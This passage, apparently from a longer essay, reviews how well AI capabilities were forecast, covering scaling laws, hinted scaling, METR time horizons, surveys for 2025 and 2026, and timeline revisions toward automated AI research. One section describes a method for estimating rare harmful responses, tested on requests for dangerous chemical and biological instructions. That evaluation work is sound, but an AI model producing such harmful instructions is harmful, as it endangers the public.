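The trend could also depend on the details of an experiment. On one test of common sense, performance rose and fell in one study but improved steadily in another, which used different models and a different number of answer choices. Some of the irregular results may come from the tests rather than the models. On a reading test, one set of models showed no trend only because their losses were all too similar. The 39% figure is a good reason to check a scaling law before trusting it, but it is not a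 fixed limit on what people can predict.

One approach is to predict an ability from other abilities instead of from computation. *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024) used standard benchmark scores for 77 public models from 21 families. Three numbers per model accounted for about 97% of the variation in these scores, and one of them, a kind of general ability, accounted for nearly 80%. Within each family, general ability rose steadily with the logarithm of computation. The families differed mainly in how much ability they got from the same computation.

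Ruan and colleagues then fitted a curve from these numbers to performance on harder tasks. With a curve fitted only to models weaker than GPT-3.5, they accurately predicted how well GPT-4 would do as an agent. They could also predict how much step-by-step reasoning would help larger models, which partly answers the objection that techniques invented after training make forecasts useless. But GPT-4 already existed, and its scores on standard tests went into the prediction. The method can be used to estimate how a model will do on a harder task once its standard test scores are known. It can't be used to predict those scores before training, or the effect of a technique that nobody has tried.

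Snell and colleagues tried to predict when an ability would appear while every available model still scored no better than guessing. They fine-tuned small models on the task and found that these models began to succeed at a higher loss than models without fine-tuning. The more examples they trained on, the higher this loss was. They fitted a curve to this relationship and extended it back to estimate the loss at which the ability would appear without fine-tuning, in a model that sees only a few examples in its prompt.

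The method worked on four benchmarks, and in some cases it predicted abilities that would require up to four times as much computation as the experiment's models had used. That is a small increase by past standards, since GPT-3 took about 20,000 times as much computation as the original GPT. A company might be able to use the method to anticipate the abilities of its next model, but not of the one after that.

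van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues (2026), in *Hinted Scaling Laws*, have extended the range considerably. They make each problem easier by giving the model part of the solution. For example, they may show it a worked solution with half of the words hidden. Small models that fail the original problem can then solve some of the easier versions, which gives researchers a trend to extend. The basic form of their law is

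accuracy = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), where z = β₁·log C + β₂·H + β₃.

Here H is the amount of help and the βs are constants. The full version also lets accuracy level off above 0% and below 100%. More help and more computation both raise z, so the small models' results with help indicate how larger models will do without it. To make the forecast, the researchers set H to zero and C to the size of the larger model.

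They tested this on a series of models that differed mainly in scale, using GSM8K, a benchmark of school maths word problems. Without hints, models trained with fewer than about 10²² calculations scored close to zero. Given half of the solution as a hint, models trained with around a thousandth of that computation scored above 7%. The largest model, trained with 10²³ calculations, solved 25.9% of the problems without hints. A forecast from models trained with at most 10²⁰ calculations came within 3 percentage points of that score, while an ordinary scaling law was 13 points too low. Across several model families and three benchmarks, hints reduced the median forecast error from 21 points to 4.3.

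This large improvement weakens the claim that nobody can predict an emergent ability. The best forecasts over a factor of 1,000 required a second model that had seen the solutions and helped choose each word, but simpler hints also worked well. All these methods need a benchmark with known solutions. The researchers also used an appendix for cases in which even the largest model scored zero on the original problems, because they considered those predictions trivial. A safety team would care about these cases because they show how often the method predicts an ability that then fails to appear.

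### From a small test to millions of users

A harmful response can be so rare that it never comes up in testing. If each request has a probability p of producing one, the chance of at least one in n requests is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If a problem occurs in one in 100,000 requests, a test of 1,000 requests has about a 1% chance of revealing it. After 100,000 requests from users, there is a 63% chance that it has occurred, and after a million it is almost certain. A company could therefore test a model in good faith, find nothing, and still see the harm soon after release.

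In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) used a small test to estimate the risk of rare harmful responses. They measured how likely each request was to produce a harmful response, even if it had not yet produced one. In most of their misuse tests, they chose a specific harmful sentence or keyword in advance and measured its probability. A few requests are usually much riskier than the rest. After a mathematical transformation, the ten highest risks lie close to a straight line when plotted against the logarithm of the number of requests. Extending the line gives an estimate of how risky the worst request in a much larger sample would be.

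The researchers tried this with requests, written by another AI model, for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 requests to predict the highest risk among 90,000, their forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 86% of the time. That margin is wide, since a forecast of 1% could mean anything from 0.1% to 10%. But the forecast is much more informative than a test that finds no harmful responses and doesn't show how close the model came to producing one.

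The method assumes that users will send the same kinds of requests as the testers, only more of them. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that attackers may change their requests after seeing how a model responds, and that people may find new uses for a more capable model. OpenAI had this problem with GPT-3, which customers used for medical spam more often than the company expected. A better estimate of how GPT-3 responded to political prompts would not have helped OpenAI predict the spam.

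### From ability to misuse

Even a perfect forecast of what a model can do would not be enough to predict misuse. Someone also has to have access to the model, want what it can produce, and expect the gain to outweigh the effort and risk. These conditions can change while the model stays the same, and each has limited misuse at a different time.

Students lacked the access they needed to cheat with language models until OpenAI released ChatGPT for free. A forecaster trying to predict the rise in cheating needed to know the company's product plans more than the loss of its next model.

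Many propagandists had access to AI models but gained little from them, because they could not find readers. For hackers, more capable agents made more attacks worthwhile. Predicting the rise in attacks would have required estimating how reliable agents would become, what attacks cost, how much victims would pay and how quickly defenders would fix known flaws. Researchers can measure agents' reliability on a benchmark, but they have no comparable series of small experiments from which to extrapolate the other three.

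## Capability forecasts made for 2025 and 2026

Forecasters who had badly underestimated language models in 2021 and 2022 made new predictions at the end of 2024, with several more years of data to extrapolate from. They did much better on benchmark scores, but less well on revenue, risk and public opinion.

### The AI Digest survey for 2025

AI Digest, a website about AI progress, asked its readers in late 2024 to predict where AI would stand a year later. Epoch AI, a research organisation, reports that 421 people answered, and most found the survey through X or AI Digest's newsletter. They were not typical AI researchers. About three quarters had some experience in the field, but most of those had five years or less. Half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030, while the researchers surveyed in 2023 put the date at 2047.

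| Benchmark | Best score before the survey | Median forecast for end of 2025 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (open-ended machine-learning problems) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (real software problems) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (hacking competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple tasks on a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (extremely hard maths problems) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |

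On RE-Bench, 0 is the score of the code that the model starts with and 1 is that of a human expert's solution.

These errors were much smaller than the one on MATH in the 2021 contest, and some forecasts were too high while others were too low. Epoch AI called the OSWorld forecast fairly close when the result stood at 66.3%. After the correction to 72.6%, the OSWorld forecast was further off than the one for SWE-bench Verified.

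The forecasters also had some luck with timing. In December 2024, while the survey was open, OpenAI announced o3, a model that reasons at length before it answers. It raised the best score on FrontierMath from 2% to 24%, a larger gain than AI made on that benchmark in all of 2025. According to AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, 275 of the 413 people on the survey's leaderboard submitted their forecasts after o3 was announced. The accurate median for FrontierMath therefore does not show that people can foresee such a jump. Ajeya Cotra, who came third, submitted her forecasts about a week before the announcement. On her blog, Planned Obsolescence, she wrote that she had been too optimistic about nearly every benchmark except FrontierMath.

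Forecasters most underestimated progress in hacking, the ability that mattered most for the attacks of autumn 2026. Epoch AI read the respondents' explanations and found that some had not extended the existing trend. Others expected companies to avoid reporting high scores, because a model that is good at hacking invites scrutiny.

The survey also asked whether OpenAI would raise its own ratings of how dangerous its models were. The median respondent gave a 60% chance of a higher rating for hacking, 65% for acting autonomously, and 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. OpenAI raised all three. The average Brier score was

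(0.16 + 0.1225 + 0.49) / 3 ≈ 0.26,

slightly worse than the 0.25 for answering 50% each time. Three related questions are not much of a test, and they depended on OpenAI's decisions as well as its models' abilities. OpenAI dropped its fourth category, persuasion, so nobody could score that forecast.

Respondents expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have a combined annualised revenue (one month's revenue times twelve) of $16 billion by the end of 2025. The actual figure was $30.4 billion. The survey gave respondents an outdated starting point of $4.7 billion, but the true figure at the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion. If they had applied the same growth to the correct figure, they would have predicted about $22 billion, so the outdated starting point explains about 40% of the error.

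But they overestimated public concern. They expected 2% of Americans to name computers or technological change as the country's most important problem, and only about 0.6% did.

Respondents who expected human-level AI by 2030 predicted benchmark results just as accurately as those who expected it later. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that Kokotajlo leads, noted that accurate forecasts from the first group would "naively" suggest that human-level AI is on track for 2030. But a year of accurate forecasts can't settle when it will arrive, because someone can predict rapid gains on benchmarks and still believe that the remaining obstacles are ones that benchmarks don't measure.

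### The first year of "AI 2027"

In April 2025, Kokotajlo and colleagues published "AI 2027", a scenario in which AI takes over AI research during 2027 and quickly becomes far more capable than people. It resembled his 2021 story but contained more numbers. Astral Codex Ten reported at the time that Kokotajlo's median date for this had already slipped to 2028. The scenario kept 2027 because he still thought it the most likely single year, though his co-authors mostly expected a later date. Somewhat slower progress than the scenario describes would therefore be consistent with their forecasts.

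*Grading AI 2027's 2025 predictions*, a self-assessment from early 2026, compared the speed of real progress with the speed in the scenario for each numerical prediction. AI 2027 had predicted that the top score on SWE-bench Verified would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but the best model reached only 74.5%, which was about a fifth of the expected gain. OpenAI's revenue slightly exceeded the forecast of $18 billion.

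Overall, they put progress at roughly 65% of the scenario's pace by averaging across categories such as revenue and computing power. Averaging the 15 individual predictions instead gave 75%, with a median of 84%, because seven of them concerned computing power, which had grown nearly on schedule. Either method is defensible, but quoting only one of these numbers makes the grading look more exact than it was.

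Coding time horizons, the length of programming task an AI system can complete, grew at 1.04 times the pace of a central trajectory from the forecasters' model. They grew at only 0.66 times the pace of the curve the forecasters originally published, which contained an error, so the published graph was a less accurate forecast than the model itself.

Most of the scenario's qualitative predictions also held up. AI agents impressed people in demonstrations and were unreliable in practice, but many companies used them anyway. Some of the predictions, however, described what was already happening. The authors admit, for example, that their account of how companies train models to follow a written specification was already true when they published it.

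In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, published in August 2026, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead raised their estimate to between 70% and 90% of the scenario's pace. Some of the increase may have come from removing old predictions from the test, including the one about benchmarks in mid-2025. Their biggest numerical error was again in predicting public concern. They had also predicted that China would bring its AI projects together under state direction by mid-2026, but saw no sign that it had.

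### Why training size stopped being a good guide

Anyone extrapolating from model size in early 2025 had good reason to predict a slow year. Carlini (2025) recalls in *My Thoughts on the Future of "AI"* that only six months earlier, people had been saying language models had plateaued at about GPT-4's level. GPT-4.5, a much larger model that OpenAI released in February 2025, then did only slightly better than GPT-4 on nearly every benchmark.

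Reasoning models got around this. Carlini describes how DeepSeek, a Chinese company, built its reasoning model R1 from an existing model, V3. DeepSeek gave V3 many hard problems and trained it to repeat the kinds of attempts that led to right answers. This method, a form of reinforcement learning, works best when a computer can check the answer, as in mathematics and programming. The underlying model does not need to be larger, and it can improve further without more training if users let it think for longer.

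A forecast based on the size of the training run left out two of the three things that now determined a model's ability. The AI Futures Project's best guess is that in 2025 no company carried out a training run substantially larger than GPT-4.5's, but scores on FrontierMath still rose from 24% to 41%.

It was also hard to predict how long reinforcement learning would keep producing gains. A company that uses 1% of its computing power for reinforcement learning can increase that amount thirtyfold with the computing power it already has. After that, the amount can grow only about as fast as the company's total computing power. *METR Time Horizons*, a 2026 article on LessWrong, predicted that progress would slow in 2026 or 2027 for this reason, but no slowdown was apparent by November 2026.

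Progress in pretraining, the older kind of training, had sped up too. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, examined figures that OpenAI published for 13 of its models. The models' loss on a fixed sample of the company's own code fell by 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026, and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast. Two broader measures of capability show no matching break in the trend, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). One possible explanation, which researchers at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, offer only as a hypothesis, is that models differ in how much they gain from writing longer answers. A forecaster who had known about the drop in loss in advance might still have overestimated the gains in capability.

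### Time horizons and the forecasts for 2026

METR's time horizons have become the most widely used basis for forecasts. METR's method amounts to fitting a curve such as

chance of success = 1/(1 + (t/h)^k),

where t is the time a skilled person needs for a task, h is the model's time horizon and k determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance is 50%. If k is 1, a model with a 12-hour horizon succeeds 80% of the time on three-hour tasks, so the "80% horizon" is much shorter than the usual one.

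METR originally found that time horizons doubled every seven months, or grew by a factor of about 3.3 a year. When longer tasks and newer models were included, growth since 2024 looked more like a factor of ten a year, or a doubling every 3.6 months. Forecasts for 2026 mostly depended on which trend forecasters used.

In January 2026, the longest measured time horizon was 4 hours 49 minutes, for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. Cotra predicted that the longest horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year, with a 20% chance that it would exceed about 40 hours. A few weeks later, METR estimated the horizon of the next version, Opus 4.6, at around 12 hours. Less than two months after making her forecast, Cotra (2026) called it much too conservative in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* and guessed that horizons would pass 100 hours by December.

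*AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that by late November the best models could do tasks that take a person about a work week. If that means 40 hours, Cotra's first forecast was too low and her second has so far been too high. Extending the faster trend through the year after Opus 4.5's release would have given 48 hours, closer than either forecast. As in the 2022 tournament, extrapolating a simple trend was hard to beat, but this depended on choosing the right trend.

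Other forecasters were more cautious. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports a survey that opened in April 2026. Experts, superforecasters and the public all predicted that the 80% horizon would rise from 1.5 hours to between 3 and 3.5 hours by the end of the year. That implies doubling about every seven months, which matches the old trend. At the faster pace, the horizon would reach between seven and eight hours. The median expert thought an eight-hour horizon would not become 50% likely until 2030.

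These grades are rough because the horizons themselves are uncertain. METR's range for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) included 31 long tasks, but METR had human times for only five of them and estimated the rest. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, found that a plausible systematic error in the human times could move horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way. A horizon of 40 hours could then be anywhere from 17 to 92, which would make Cotra's January forecast look reasonable. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, so forecasts of the rate of growth are easier to grade.

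However, a constant doubling time does not mean that models gain ability at a constant rate. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and found that those taking people 2 to 30 minutes were all about equally hard for AI. Raising the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Some of the earlier growth may have been easier to achieve than it looked.

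The 2026 AI Digest survey asks directly for the doubling time, along with benchmark scores, revenue and public opinion, and most of the answers depend on end-of-December figures. Manifold's prediction market *What will be the METR time horizon doubling time in 2026?* at one point gave a 53% chance of less than four months. The 3.6 months that Faisal reports for November would fall in that range.

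Cotra's other forecasts for the year are also unresolved. She expected combined revenue of $110 billion and a score of 169 on an Epoch AI index that combines many benchmarks. The index rose from 154 in January to 161 in August, which was slightly behind her forecast, while time horizons were ahead of what she had predicted.

### One group's changing dates

The AI Futures Project has published several revisions of its forecasts, which show how unstable long-range dates can be. Its main milestone was full coding automation, the point at which a leading AI company would rather lose its human programmers than stop using AI to write code.

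| Published | Forecast | Main reason for the change |
|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | A new model gave dates 3 to 5 years later than the April 2025 model | Less speed-up expected from partly automated research |
| April 2026 | Kokotajlo's median moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 | Faster time horizons and a lower bar for automation |
| August 2026 | Medians of November 2027 (Kokotajlo), January 2029 (Halstead) and January 2030 (Lifland) | New methods based on productivity and revenue |
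| November 2026 | All authors expected AI to replace the best human researchers in 2027 | METR's report on Anthropic |

The December change came mostly from better modelling. In the old model, the forecasters had assumed that AI would speed up research a great deal before it could do all the coding, and in the new one they assumed a smaller speedup. Their own dates moved less than the model's because they had never fully trusted the old model. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* gives Lifland's median for a similar milestone as 2030 at the time when the old model's was December 2028.

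In April 2026, AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) cited both new measurements and a change of judgement. Kokotajlo had thought that full coding automation would require an 80% horizon of three years, but Opus 4.6 impressed him so much that he lowered this to one year. With horizons doubling every 3.6 months, this change alone would bring his forecast date forward by almost six months.

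By August the group wanted a method that relied less on time horizons, because nobody knows what horizon full automation requires. It turned to uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers. Kokotajlo estimated that uplift was 2, that uplift minus 1 doubled every five months, and that automation would come at an uplift of 20. The wait is then

5 × log₂((20 − 1)/(2 − 1)) ≈ 21 months,

which gives May 2028. The answer depends heavily on today's uplift, and the available estimates disagreed widely. A METR study found 1.04 to 1.2, probably an underestimate, while Anthropic's staff reported an average of 4. Putting 1.2 into the formula gives spring 2029, and 4 gives autumn 2027.

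On 5 November, METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises its estimate that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. On a multiplicative scale, that share of a doubling is a speed-up of about 1.7 times (2^0.8).

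Five days later, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that this was five months ahead of "AI 2027". In August, even the most aggressive version of their model had given less than a 4% chance of such a large speed-up by November. They also gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI would beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Both forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows development.

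If METR is right, such a large error was a good reason to change the forecast. But METR's range is wide. With the same 80% share, a total acceleration of 1.3 would mean that AI had sped up progress by only about 1.2 times, and a total of 3 would mean 2.4 times. Outsiders also can't check most of the case, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Lifland and colleagues extrapolated in several ways and got dates from February 2027 to mid-2028, but most of these methods started from the same report or from Anthropic's own data, so their rough agreement adds little support for those dates.

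Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, thought the METR report was strong evidence that AI would soon automate AI research, but only moderate evidence that progress would then keep accelerating. Even with more automated researchers, experiments might still have to wait for computing power.

The published medians make these forecasters look more certain than they were. In August, Lifland's 10th-to-90th-percentile range for full coding automation ran from June 2027 to October 2070, so a shift of a few years in the median is not very surprising. Still, anyone who in 2025 or early 2026 made plans around a single forecast date would soon have had to change them.

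### Mathematics, freelance work and biology

The AI Futures Project had a trend it could revise, but in other areas results arrived so far ahead of the expected dates that small revisions would not have corrected the forecasts.

When Grace and colleagues surveyed AI researchers in 2023, the median respondent expected that AI would not solve a famous open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, until about 2050. The Clay Mathematics Institute had offered a million dollars for each of these seven problems. One of them, the Riemann hypothesis, was proved with the help of AI in November 2026. Even Cotra, who expected fast progress, wrote in January 2026 that AI would probably not be able to produce a paper worthy of a top mathematics journal by the end of the year. In May 2026, an OpenAI model disproved a conjecture that Paul Erdős had posed in 1946.

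AI advanced so fast in mathematics partly because reinforcement learning works well there. A model can be brilliant at proofs while mediocre at much else, whereas researchers in 2023 might have expected AI to solve a famous problem only after mastering everything a professional mathematician does.

Freelance work is harder to check automatically, but progress there was also fast. The Remote Labor Index, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in October 2025, gives AI agents real paid projects and counts how often reviewers judge the result at least as good as a professional's. The best agent initially scored 2.5%. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 41.3% for its Claude Fable 5.2 model and about 21% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, so both still fell short on most of the projects. As with MATH in 2021, a very low first score was a poor predictor of scores a year later.

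For a 2025 study, the Forecasting Research Institute asked biosecurity experts and superforecasters when a language model would match a top team of virologists on a test of laboratory problem-solving. Most expected this after 2030, but when researchers ran the test, they found that OpenAI's o3 already matched such a team. The median expert had put the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if models had this ability.

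A good test score does not show that a novice could make a pathogen, so the study is better evidence about forecasting than about the risk itself. The experts' warnings depended on an ability they believed was years away. Nobody had told them that it already existed, and no extrapolation can make up for that missing information.

### Whether adoption sets the pace

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) accept that capabilities will keep improving quickly and that AI will transform society, but argue that the effects will arrive more slowly because people and organisations must change how they work before they can benefit. They also see a widening gap between tasks whose results are easy to verify and open-ended ones. On this view, a forecaster could predict every benchmark result correctly and still expect the consequences years too early.

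METR's latest tests support the point about open-ended work. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, added tasks that require judgement. When models designed new AI evaluations, METR's staff found none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

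Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, looked at how staff at OpenAI and Google use AI in their own work. At an 80% success rate, time horizons estimated from benchmarks were 33 times as long as those OpenAI saw internally, and 41 times as long as Google's. This gap makes it risky to use METR's measurements to forecast what AI will do in an office, though it does not make them wrong, because benchmark tasks differ from everyday work.

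An experiment by METR found that AI tools from early 2025 made experienced programmers slower, even as sales of such tools were rising rapidly. High revenue is therefore evidence that people are adopting AI, but it doesn't measure how much they gain from it.

Revenue is still the strongest evidence against the simplest form of the argument, that slow adoption is the main limit. If it were, people who expected unusually fast technical progress should have overestimated sales, but the AI Digest respondents predicted about half the true figure. Companies and their customers can evidently start paying for AI very quickly, even if they take much longer to reorganise around it.

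The argument also fits institutions better than individuals. A hospital or a bank has to retrain staff, satisfy regulators and decide who is responsible for mistakes. A student who uses AI to write an essay doesn't have to reorganise anything, and neither does a criminal who uses an agent to attack a neglected server.
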